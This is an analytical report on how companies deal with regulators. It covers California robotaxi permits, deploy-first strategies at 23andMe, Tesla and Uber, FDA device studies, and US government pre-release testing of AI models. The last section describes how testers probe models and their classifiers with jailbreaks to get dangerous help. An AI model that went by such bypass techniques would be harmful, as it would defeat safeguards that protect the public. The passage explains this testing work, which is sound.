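Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, applied to the California Public Utilities Commission in November 2021 and won approval for paid driverless rides on 2 June 2022, 14 months before Waymo, according to the commission's list of applications. In August 2023 the commission approved a larger Cruise service and Waymo's first paid driverless service on the same day. Within a week, San Francisco's transport and planning agencies asked the commission to suspend both decisions.

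On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for driverless testing. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not showing officials the video of the dragging.

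Cruise replied that it had shown them the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the video over a poor internet connection and had not told officials about the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and it agreed to pay $500,000.

Cruise had gone through every step of the permit process and met officials the day after the crash. Frequent contact gives a regulator more chances to learn of a problem, but a company still has to volunteer what the regulator doesn't know to ask about. Staged permits depend heavily on such disclosure because each decision relies on data from the company.

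The commission put Cruise's August 2023 approval on hold, and Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The suspension made both problems worse, but Cruise was already spending heavily, and General Motors might eventually have closed the service anyway.

### Tesla's unused permit

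Tesla has held California's entry-level permit, which allows testing with a driver, for about a decade. It had recorded only 562 test miles since 2016, and none since 2019, according to Reuters. At the end of February 2026, a DMV spokesperson said the company had not applied for any other permit. Over the previous year, its chief executive, Elon Musk, had repeatedly said that a driverless service in California was months away and waiting for regulators.

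Under the rules adopted two months later, Tesla would need more than 49,000 additional miles with a driver before it could apply to test without one, even if every old mile counted. It would then need 50,000 driverless miles, a DMV deployment permit and the commission's approval. A company of Tesla's size could cover the distance in weeks with a large fleet, so the required reports may be a bigger obstacle than the mileage. In comments on the draft rules, Tesla questioned the need for minimum mileage and for testing on the state's roads, and called the reporting requirements "overly burdensome".

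Tesla runs a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area with human drivers who use its driver-assistance software. The service is lawful, unlike the tests that Uber once ran in San Francisco without a permit, but it produces none of the official test mileage that Tesla would need. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has advised the DMV, told Reuters that "regulators are ready, and they are not." If he is right, Tesla's lack of permits may reflect the state of its technology more than a decision about how to deal with regulators.

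### Barred from the freeways

Waymo had a serious setback despite its long preparation. It opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In May 2026 it withdrew from freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami because its cars had trouble in construction zones (SFist, 2026). A day earlier, it had suspended service in four other cities because of extreme weather and cars that drove into flooded areas.

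Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports that Waymo then recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software and resumed freeway rides in late July. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from driverless rides and tests on every freeway in the state. The agency said the incursions had continued "despite a prior restriction and corrective actions" after similar incidents in May.

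Waymo said the latest encounters on that freeway had caused no injuries or collisions. It paused freeway rides in all its markets but kept providing more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets. It must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it can return to California's freeways.

Suppose a car wrongly enters a work zone once in every 100,000 freeway miles. It would have about a 78 percent chance of completing 25,000 test miles without making that mistake, so the extra testing that California now requires for a new type of road would usually not reveal the fault. A fleet driving a million freeway miles a month would make the same mistake about ten times a month. A staged permit can't guarantee that each stage will reveal the problems of the next, because some problems are too rare to appear until many more cars are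 on the road.

The permit allowed the DMV to respond narrowly, by removing freeways and leaving the rest of the service running. The order doesn't seem to prevent tests with a driver, so Waymo has in effect gone back to the first step on freeways while keeping its full permission elsewhere. The DMV acted before anyone was hurt in the November incidents, but Waymo had already had one chance to fix the fault, and workers were exposed to it again. The public didn't learn of the order until six days after it took effect.

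### Other ways into Nevada and London

Despite its thin record in California, Tesla won approval in neighbouring Nevada. On 20 August 2026 the Nevada Transportation Authority approved paid driverless services in the county that includes Las Vegas. Tesla may run up to 5,000 vehicles in its first 12 months, while Waymo and Uber's subsidiary Aviari may each run up to 1,000, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). A day earlier, Popa (2026) reported in *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*, on the technology news site The Next Web, that the regulator had allowed Tesla ten cars, with a speed limit of 45 miles per hour and no airport pickups. The state's announcement does not include the lower figure.

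The 5,000-vehicle limit matches Tesla's request, so it is weak evidence of how the authority ranked the three companies' safety. None of them could carry passengers until staff had checked vehicle inspections, insurance and other conditions. They also need further approval to change their operating area or other limits, and the county's permission to serve the airport. Still, Tesla won the right to a fleet five times the size of Waymo's without completing California's steps, so a company that only wanted the largest fleet allowance would have had little reason to start with California.

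Nevada's decision also shows a limit on what one state's permits can achieve. A company that finds California's tests too demanding can launch elsewhere and return later with data and customers. The tests then delay the service in California but don't prevent the risk, which people in other states face first.

Britain opened a permit scheme for driverless passenger services on 15 May 2026, but London's first robotaxi service didn't use it. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September under ordinary private-hire licences. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that these licences require a human driver who is ready to take over and legally responsible for the journey. The new scheme allows trials without a driver, but no operator in London had completed the scheme's first stage by early September.

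The older licence kept a person in charge of every car, so using it wasn't a way around safety rules. In practice it gave Wayve something close to California's first step, but with paying customers. The company could start sooner and gather experience before asking for permission to remove the driver. A count of applications to the new scheme would leave out this kind of preparation.

### How often the cars crash

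The best evidence on crash rates comes from Waymo. Kusano and colleagues, who work for the company, examined 56.7 million miles that its cars drove without anyone behind the wheel up to January 2025. They used crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. They compared the cars with human drivers of similar vehicles on similar types of road in the same cities: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

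Waymo's cars were in 85 percent fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or death. The margin of error is wide, from 39 to 99 percent, because such crashes are rare. The cars were in 96 percent fewer injury-causing crashes between vehicles at intersections, with a margin of error from 87 to 99 percent.

A separate study with the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims, which don't depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims and 88 percent fewer property-damage claims than the insurer would expect from human drivers. Waymo employees worked on this study too, but the insurer had its own claims data and a financial interest in measuring risk correctly.

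These results have three limitations when applied to Waymo's service today. The human average includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so the cars may have a smaller advantage over a careful driver. Human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death over 56.7 million miles, so the study can't show whether Waymo prevents deaths. The data also end ten months before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public, so they don't cover the driving for which California later restricted the company.

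In September 2023, Cruise also reported 65 percent fewer collisions over its first million driverless miles than human ride-hail drivers would have had in similar conditions. It lost its permits the following month. A million miles was far too few to measure how often rare, severe events happen, and the figures couldn't show how the company would behave after such an event.

Tesla recorded no driverless miles in California through 2025, so it has no driverless crash rate there to compare with Waymo's. Figures from its small service in Austin would cover different streets and far fewer miles. Comparing them directly with Waymo's would mix the effects of the system and the place.

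### Three kinds of success

The three companies rank differently depending on whether success means an early launch, few crashes or keeping the permission.

| Outcome in California | Waymo | Cruise | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for paid driverless rides | August 2023 | June 2022 | None by February 2026 |
| Crash record | Far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, mostly before freeway service | Fewer collisions in its own early figures, then a severe crash | No driverless miles recorded through 2025 |
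| Permission | Still valid on ordinary streets, barred from freeways in November 2026 | Driverless permits suspended in October 2023, service never resumed | Entry-level permit only |

Cruise moved the fastest, but within 17 months of its first approval for paid rides it had lost all its permission to run driverless cars. Waymo moved more slowly and has the strongest safety evidence, but it still lost part of its permission. Tesla has not lost any such permission in California because it has never had a driverless service there.

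These outcomes can also conflict. A company that reports every problem may lose permission more often than one that hides them, at least until the regulator finds out. A regulator that readily restricts services will keep people safer but make permissions look easy to lose. The freeway ban hurts Waymo's business but may make construction workers safer.

### Why three companies are too few

It is tempting to conclude that working patiently with the DMV made Waymo's cars safe. To test this, a researcher would have to separate strategy from the other things that differ between the companies. In the simplest form:

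*outcome = a + b × (early engagement) + c × (technology) + d × (money)*

Three companies provide only three equations for four unknown numbers, which is not enough to estimate *b*, the effect of early engagement. Many values of *b* fit the facts perfectly, including zero and large values.

The companies' actual histories are even less helpful. Waymo and Cruise both went through California's steps, and both used lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers, so neither strategy nor choice of sensors can easily explain why Waymo kept most of its permission and Cruise didn't. Tesla differs from both in its strategy and in its technology, which relies on cameras, so comparing it with them can't show which difference matters. Chance also played a part, since Cruise's decisive problem with the DMV began when a car driven by a human knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car.

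Early engagement may also be a result of good technology rather than a cause of it. A company whose cars already drive well has good reason to record test miles, because they will support its application, while one whose cars still need frequent help may prefer to avoid the reports. In the earlier examples, strong firms were likewise more likely to seek advice.

For the public, this selection effect is less of a drawback than it was for the financial sandboxes. A permit scheme is supposed to keep weak systems off the road, and it can do that without improving any of the cars. The California State Assembly counted 36 companies with permits to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, but only six with permits to test without one. Some of the rest may have failed to meet the standard, while others may have run out of money or decided to test elsewhere. If the DMV mainly stopped the dangerous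 ones, the scheme is worth having. But a company deciding how to deal with regulators also needs to know whether the process would make its own cars better.

Comparing Waymo's crash rate in California with its rate in Arizona wouldn't show whether California's rules make the cars safer either. The company can use what it learns in San Francisco to improve its cars in Phoenix, so the rules might make both fleets safer without creating a difference in their crash rates.

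A more promising method would be to follow many companies as regulators widen their permits. Researchers could compare failures per mile before and after each new area or type of road is added, and check whether the earlier test data had predicted the later failures. California already has much of the data needed. Permit holders recorded more than nine million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), and the new rules require more detailed reports on system failures and stuck cars.

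Trucks would suit such a study. California barred heavy driverless trucks until April 2026, while companies developed them in states such as Texas. In August the DMV gave its first truck-testing permits to Aurora and Kodiak, for testing with a safety driver on board. Researchers could record the companies' results in other states before California's staged permits have had time to affect them. But the permit scheme may not last long enough for the study. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, reports that the Teamsters union has asked a court to repeal the rules, arguing that the DMV failed to study their economic effects properly. A bill in Congress would go further and stop states from restricting driverless vehicles whose makers have a safety case, according to Sidley.

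## Deploying first and settling with the regulator later

A company that launches without the regulator's agreement may argue that the rules don't cover its product, or certify the product itself where the law allows. It can also move to a place with fewer rules, or grow until a ban would anger too many voters. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) describes companies for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. Other companies that deploy first just want to make sales before the regulator decides.

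### 23andMe and the claim that no approval was needed

In late 2007 the Californian company 23andMe began selling genetic tests by post. Customers sent in saliva and received estimates of their risk of various diseases, which the company presented as information rather than medical diagnosis. The FDA told 23andMe in June 2010 that the service was a medical device and needed clearance. The company kept selling it and filed its first applications for clearance two years later.

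On 22 November 2013 the FDA sent 23andMe a warning letter ordering it to stop marketing its genetic test. By the agency's count, the two sides had held more than 14 meetings and calls, but 23andMe still hadn't shown that its results were accurate. The company hadn't contacted the FDA since May, but had started advertising on television in the meantime. The agency feared that a false alarm about a breast cancer gene could lead a woman to have unnecessary surgery, and that customers might change their medication doses on their own.

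Two weeks later 23andMe stopped giving health reports to new customers. In February 2015 the FDA authorised the company's first health test, which checked whether people carried the gene for Bloom syndrome, a rare inherited disorder. It authorised risk reports on ten diseases in April 2017 and a test for three variants in breast cancer genes in March 2018.

By deploying first, 23andMe gained six years of sales and more than 400,000 customers, whose genetic data were also useful for drug research. But it then had to stop offering health reports to new American customers for almost two years, and disease-risk reports for more than three. Nobody had systematically recorded what happened to the early customers, and the early sales did little to help the company win the later authorisations. Those relied on published research and on new studies of whether the test was accurate and whether customers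 understood the results.

The FDA can seize an unapproved device or ask a court to stop its sale, but officials first have to decide that the case is worth the effort. The agency first wrote to 23andMe more than three years before ordering it to stop. A company can therefore keep selling long after the regulator has rejected its argument. The eye-scan company could hope for the same if it called its product wellness information.

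### Tesla, Zoox and cars without steering wheels

Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, which is risky when the safety standards don't seem to allow the design. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, has no permanently attached pedals, steering wheel or mirrors. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) quotes the federal rule on brakes: "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control."

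Tesla began charging for Cybercab rides in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). A week later, the agency ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath. This kind of order is a legal demand, while an audit is only a request for information, according to Lambert's *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (2026).

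The questions in NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026) suggest two possible defences. Tesla might argue that standards written for human drivers don't apply to a car that never has one, much as 23andMe argued that device rules didn't apply to information. Or it might have certified the car with temporary controls and then removed them. NHTSA asks how that would comply with the federal ban on disabling required safety equipment.

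Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. It has since answered, but Rivers reports that it marked the entire response as confidential business information. Competitors therefore can't learn from Tesla's reasoning, and the public can't judge it.

Under the order, Tesla faces penalties of up to $139 million if it fails to answer fully and truthfully. But a single violation costs at most $27,874 a day, so the fine would take more than 13 years to reach the maximum. A month without answering would cost about $836,000, which Tesla could easily afford. Possible prison sentences of up to 15 years for falsifying or withholding information are probably a stronger incentive to answer honestly.

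Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox tried the same approach four years earlier. NHTSA (2025) calls Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying its vehicle instead of asking for an exemption from the standards.

| Step | Zoox | Tesla Cybercab |
|---|---|---|
| Company certifies the vehicle | Announced July 2022 | By 3 September 2026 |
| NHTSA orders it to answer questions | 6 September 2022 | 10 September 2026 |
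| NHTSA opens an audit | 3 March 2023 | 3 September 2026 |
| NHTSA reports on its inspection | December 2024 | No report published by early November 2026 |
| Exemption for demonstrations | 4 August 2025 | None |
| Exemption for paid service | July 2026 | None |

The inspectors examined two Zoox vehicles and found several apparent breaches of the standards. After talks with the agency, Zoox applied in June 2025 for an exemption to demonstrate its vehicles and received it within about two months. The exemption required Zoox to remove or cover every statement that the vehicles met all the standards.

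The later exemption for paid service covers parts of eight standards, according to NHTSA. It allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year, the most current law permits, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). To grant it, the agency had to find that the vehicle was as safe as one that met the standards. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops and can't sell the vehicles to the public. NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if it sees serious safety problems, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026).

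Zoox therefore received federal permission for paid rides four years after certifying its vehicle itself, and it still needed state and local approvals. But applying in 2022 might not have been quicker. General Motors asked for an exemption for a similar Cruise vehicle in February 2022 and still had no decision when it abandoned the vehicle in July 2024. NHTSA has since become faster. It published Zoox's commercial application for comment in the Federal Register in March 2026 and granted it less than five months later.

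Tesla has gained the most from self-certification so far, because it could charge passengers from the first day. NHTSA can still order a recall or seek fines if it finds the cars break the rules. Over two years passed between NHTSA's first order to Zoox and the inspection report. At that pace, Tesla would receive its report in about December 2028.

Self-certification normally stops working when the regulator proves a breach, but the standards may have changed by then. NHTSA has begun work on eight rule changes, including changes to the rules on brake pedals and mirrors, though Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that the existing standards will apply until that work is finished. Tesla might keep its cars on the road until the rules no longer forbid them. NHTSA has also announced an interim rule that would let vehicles built before an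 exemption qualify for one, which would make it less risky to build a fleet first and apply later.

### Uber's move to Arizona

On 14 December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the test permit that California required. It argued that the cars weren't autonomous under state law because an employee behind the wheel had to watch the road. California's DMV disagreed, and a week later it revoked the registrations of all 16 cars. A permit would have cost $150, and 20 other companies already had one.

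Uber sent its self-driving cars to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey had publicly welcomed them. The state required no special permit and, unlike California, no reports on how often the human driver had to take over. Uber could restart its tests quickly and with little paperwork.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The employee behind the wheel had been looking at a phone. The board considered this the main cause, but also blamed Uber's poor safety management and the state's insufficient oversight.

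Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. Uber closed its Arizona test programme in May and agreed in December 2020 to sell its self-driving division to Aurora.

California's rules might not have prevented the death. Uber had received a California permit in March 2017 and was testing there too, so the same crash could have happened in San Francisco. But regular reports on driver takeovers would have given Arizona officials some warning if the system often needed help.

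Regulators in the place a company leaves can no longer supervise its tests, though they still control whether it can return. Officials in the new place can withdraw permission, as Arizona's did, but if they have advertised their light rules, they may be slow to act before someone is hurt. Moving also doesn't help a company avoid stricter rules once it wants customers in the market that has them. The eye-scan company could launch in another country first, but the FDA's rules apply in every American state.

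### Ride-hailing grows ahead of the law

Uber had used the fourth route years earlier with its original business. It began offering rides in San Francisco in 2010, and within months the city and the state told it to stop operating without the required licences. It dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating. In 2012 competitors such as Lyft and Sidecar were arranging rides with drivers who used their own cars and had no commercial licence, and Uber began doing the same in 2013.

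In September 2013 the California Public Utilities Commission created a new legal category for these companies. The commission required insurance, driver training and criminal background checks but let the companies keep their business model. Many other states later passed similar rules.

As Uber grew, it gained customers who would complain to politicians if it disappeared. Pollman and Barry describe how the company rallied riders and drivers and used their support to press for changes in the law. When New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed a limit on Uber's growth in July 2015, the company added a feature to its app that showed customers how few cars they could expect under the limit. The city dropped the plan within days.

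New York froze most new for-hire vehicle licences in August 2018, when it already had more than 100,000 of these vehicles. The city could slow growth much more easily than remove cars that people already relied on. Even when regulators can no longer close a large company, they can still make it pay its drivers more, share data or buy better insurance.

Companies with popular services don't always win public votes on how they are regulated. In May 2016 voters in Austin rejected a measure that would have spared drivers for Uber and its competitor Lyft from fingerprint checks. Both companies left the city, then returned a year later after Texas passed a statewide law that overrode the city's rules.

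23andMe also had hundreds of thousands of customers, but that didn't keep the regulator from stopping its health reports. Most people take a genetic test once, whereas someone who takes an Uber to work every day notices immediately if the service stops. Uber also dealt mostly with cities and states, whose politicians had to answer to its users. The eye-scan company would be closer to 23andMe, because its patients might use the software once a year and many wouldn't know its name. Deploying first is most likely to work before a serious accident turns public opinion, and while regulators are still deciding whether they have the power to act.

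### The case for fewer gates

A gate is a point where a company must stop until the regulator gives approval. If the regulator approves a dangerous product, the victims may appear in the news, but if it delays a good one, the people who would have benefited usually never find out. Officials therefore have a reason to ask for too much evidence, especially since the company pays for it.

Some requirements also protect nobody, because regulators wrote them for an older technology. For example, a car that no human can drive doesn't need a rear-view mirror. NHTSA is rewriting rules of this kind, which suggests that at least some of the standards behind its dispute with Tesla are out of date. An exemption solves the problem for only one company, which must first pay lawyers and engineers to show that the rule is irrelevant to its product.

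Pre-market reviews also favour companies that have been through them before and know what reviewers will ask. Supporters of lighter rules argue that lawsuits and recalls can deter careless companies without giving experienced ones this advantage. American medical devices offer a good test, because the FDA has moved whole types of device into a less strictly regulated class.

### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

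Rogers studied two kinds of reclassification. Some moderate-risk devices, such as soft contact lenses, moved from Class III to Class II, so their makers no longer had to run the clinical trials that premarket approval requires. Some low-risk devices, such as ventilator tubing, moved from Class II to Class I, where makers mainly had to register their factories.

For each change, the study compared the affected device types with several groups of other devices, including similar types and types whose rules the FDA relaxed later. The groups had followed similar trends before the change. Manufacturers found the timing hard to predict, so they are unlikely to have held back new products until the change. Selection is therefore less of a problem than in the sandbox studies, where companies chose whether to apply.

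| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patent filings | Up 200% | Up 40% |
| Quality of patents | Up 200% | Up tenfold |
| Entry by firms with no earlier devices | Up tenfold | Up 200% |
| Price of procedures using the devices | No measurable change | Down 25% |
| Reports of harm | Some rose, but not significantly | Fell significantly |

These figures come from the November 2023 version of the paper, whose estimate of new entry is larger than the 600 percent increase mentioned earlier. The exact size of the increases is uncertain, but entry and innovation clearly rose. Innovation increased most among small companies and those with little experience of regulation, as supporters of fewer gates would expect.

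The fall in harm is more surprising, and Rogers attributes it to lawsuits. FDA approval protects makers of Class III devices from many claims by injured patients. At the time of these changes, makers of Class II devices generally had similar protection, and they lost it when their devices moved to Class I. This gave them a stronger reason to prevent injuries, and inventors mentioned safety more often in their patents afterwards.

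Two further results support this explanation. Safety improved most at large firms, which can't escape big claims through bankruptcy as easily as small firms can. And when the FDA later relaxed its rules for Class II devices that already lacked the legal protection, safety didn't noticeably change. This second result helps separate the effect of lawsuits from any other effects of lighter rules.

The main analysis counts reports of harm without dividing by the number of devices in use. If lighter rules led to more sales, harm per patient fell even more than the reports did. Rogers confirmed the result with usage data for some of the devices. But people may have become less likely to report harm, in which case safety improved less than the fall in reports implies.

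The study doesn't show that companies should launch new kinds of products without any review. The FDA relaxed the rules only for established devices, often after years of experience with them, and moving a device from Class III to Class II made review easier to pass but didn't remove it. The FDA took about ten years to reclassify contact lenses, partly because the data it needed were in confidential applications. Relaxing the rules for established devices sooner might therefore bring many of the benefits without allowing untested products onto the market.

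Rogers estimates that moving every Class II device to Class I could bring up to $132 billion a year in benefits. The estimate assumes that moving the remaining devices would have the same effects as moving the ones the FDA chose. That is doubtful for eye-scan software, because a patient who doesn't know about a missed diagnosis can't sue.

### Stents in Europe and America

New high-risk devices are a different case. Grennan and Town compared the American and European markets for heart stents between 2004 and 2013. Both regions required evidence of safety, but the FDA also required proof that each stent worked well, which often meant a large clinical trial. Companies typically launched in Europe first, so Europeans used some stents while American trials of the same products were still running.

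European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, against 11 in the United States, and those that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier. But much less was known about the stents sold only in Europe. Researchers had published a clinical trial for 20 percent of them, compared with 85 percent of the FDA-approved stents, and the American trials were 4.7 times as large.

Grennan and Town examined monthly purchases at many hospitals to find out whether the extra evidence was useful. If doctors are unsure how good a stent is, their use of it should vary a lot at first and settle down as they learn more. This happened in Europe for stents undergoing American trials, and average use of them also increased. Neither happened for the other stents, even though doctors were using those on patients too.

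Companies chose which stents to test in America, and the ones they chose were better on average from the start. That could explain why doctors used them more, but it less easily explains why their use became steadier, because doctors had seemed about equally uncertain about both groups of stents when they first went on sale. Grennan and Town therefore conclude that European doctors learned from the American trials.

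They then built a model that balances better information against the cost and delay of trials. In the model, the total benefit to patients and companies is greatest when European trials before sale last at least 16 to 17 months longer than the rules required, which would raise that benefit in Europe by 3 to 7 percent. American requirements were statistically indistinguishable from the best policy. Europe was also benefiting from American tests that its own rules didn't require. If the United States had adopted Europe's lower standard, Europeans would have lost 6.4 percent of the benefit they got from stents.

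The value of learning after sale depends on whether anyone collects the data. Grennan and Town found almost no learning from ordinary use in Europe, where nobody systematically linked each stent to the patient's outcome. If information from ordinary use were as good as clinical trial data and cost nothing extra, regulators could allow earlier sales and the total benefit would rise by 15 to 18 percent. That estimate is an upper limit because real follow-up costs money and is usually less reliable than a trial.

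These estimates apply to one type of implant, and they leave out how stricter rules might discourage companies from inventing new ones. Both regions also checked safety before sale, so the comparison can't show what would happen without such checks. The comparison does weaken the argument that launching early produces evidence by itself. 23andMe's early customers and the eye-scan company's 40,000 scans produced little evidence for the same reason.

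### When launching first is reasonable

Requiring fewer approvals before deployment makes most sense when the possible harm is small, visible, reversible and compensated. The company can pay for small harms, and victims and regulators can trace visible ones to the product. If the harm is reversible, a late correction still helps the people affected. If the company has to compensate them, it has a financial reason to prevent the harm.

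Harm that victims don't notice weakens that incentive, even when the law requires full compensation. Suppose the eye-scan company could prevent ten missed diagnoses, each costing a patient $100,000, by spending $500,000 on a better study. The study is worth doing because it prevents $1 million of harm. But if only one in five patients discovers the mistake and wins a claim, the company expects to save $200,000 in damages. It would skip the study unless courts awarded at least $250,000 per successful claim.

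| Case | Small? | Visible? | Reversible? | Compensated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23andMe | Usually, but a wrong result could lead to surgery | Often not | Not after surgery | Difficult without proof of an error |
| Cybercab | No, a crash can kill | Crashes are, some traffic violations aren't | Software is, injuries may not be | Probably, because Tesla can pay |
| Uber in Arizona | No | Yes | No | Uber settled with the victim's family |
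| Ride-hailing | Most bad rides, but not crashes | Crashes are, added traffic is harder to trace | Partly | Not reliably at first |

23andMe mainly fails the visibility condition. A customer told that she had a low risk of a disease would rarely discover that the report was wrong, and if she later fell ill, she couldn't easily prove that an accurate report would have helped. The FDA had good reason to require evidence before sale, at least for results that might lead to surgery or a change of medicine. Reports on harmless traits, such as curly hair, would meet all four conditions.

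The Cybercab's harms are easier to notice but can be far more serious. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis, including the Cybercab, of speeding near schools. The petition relies on three videos and lists no crashes or injuries. Such evidence can reveal a fault before anyone is hurt, but only if someone happens to film it. The missing mirrors may be harmless, which supports changing the rule, but that is not evidence of how well the software drives.

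Uber's tests in Arizona met the conditions of visibility and compensation, but these weren't enough, because paying Herzberg's family couldn't undo her death. The case for requiring permission is strongest for irreversible harms like this, especially when the victim never agreed to take part in the test.

Ordinary ride-hailing comes closer to meeting the conditions, since a late or expensive ride does little damage and customers can switch. But its early growth exposed a gap in compensation. On New Year's Eve 2013, a driver who was logged in to Uber but had no passenger hit and killed a six-year-old girl in San Francisco. Uber argued that its insurance didn't cover drivers waiting for a request, and California passed a law in 2014 to close the gap. Taxi owners who had borrowed to buy expensive licences also lost heavily, and they couldn't recover their losses by suing a careless driver.

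Regulators can sometimes create the missing conditions instead of keeping a product off the market. They can require insurance before launch, limit the number of users, or pay for follow-up examinations that reveal missed disease. Zoox's exemption creates some of these conditions by capping the fleet, requiring reports and forbidding sales to the public. When Zoox recalled its robotaxis in July 2026 because they might not detect heavy smoke, it had to update only 105 vehicles, all under its own control.

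Tesla also keeps its Cybercabs in its own fleet for now, but it hopes to deliver a small number to private buyers by the end of 2026, according to Potter's *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*. If NHTSA then decides that the cars need a brake pedal, those buyers may not be able to use them, and Tesla can no longer solve the problem by parking its own fleet.

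## Government testing of general-purpose models before release

No American law requires a company to get approval before it releases a chatbot, so a developer that launches one without asking isn't exploiting a loophole. A regulator would also struggle to say what it was approving, because nobody can list everything people will use a general-purpose model for. An agreed list of uses works for the eye-scan company because its software does one job in a few kinds of places.

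Governments that test general-purpose models mostly check whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon. They don't measure how well it reads retinal photographs, so a clinic couldn't use the results to judge the model's accuracy as a diagnostic tool.

### What happens in a test

The developer usually gives government testers remote access to a nearly finished model, days or weeks before launch. The testers set it tasks such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking into a simulated company network, then compare its results with those of earlier models and skilled people. Ideally they test a version without safeguards, because if the model refuses to write an attack, they can't tell whether it lacks the skill.

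They also test the safeguards by trying to get dangerous help from the version that the public will use. A way to bypass safeguards is called a jailbreak. Narrow jailbreaks produce one kind of forbidden answer, while universal jailbreaks work for a whole class of them. Many developers add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block risky requests or answers during a conversation. Testers can look for weaknesses more efficiently if they know what the classifiers block.

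Testing an early version of a model leaves more time for corrections but may miss faults that appear later, since developers often keep adjusting a model until launch. The results normally go to the developer first. The public may get a few paragraphs in the developer's report on the model, or a summary from the testers that leaves out anything an attacker could use.

### From voluntary agreements to an executive order

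In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report the results of their own safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Government testing continued because it was based on voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in August 2024 with a Commerce Department institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

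The White House's interest in testing grew in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the administration was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. Kevin Hassett, who leads the National Economic Council, suggested vetting models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to an essay in Just Security.

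Trump cancelled the signing of a first draft of the executive order hours before the ceremony. Lawfare attributes this partly to phone calls from technology leaders, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. Critics said that reviews would slow American companies in their race with China, and that a voluntary system could turn into licensing. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

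The version that Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether an unfinished model qualifies, let the government test it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will use it first.

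Under the order's text, the 30 days come before release to other trusted partners. Several summaries describe them as the period before public release, but the public could wait longer. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit. It covers only hacking, one of the risks that government testers usually examine, so a model that was poor at hacking but useful for making a biological weapon could fall below the threshold.

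### Withdrawn three days after launch

On 9 June, before the agencies had designed the framework, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two new models that share the same underlying model. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, while a small group of organisations got Mythos 5, which had fewer, to defend computer systems. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, a British government institute, private testers and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

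On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
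| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic withdraws both models |
| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |
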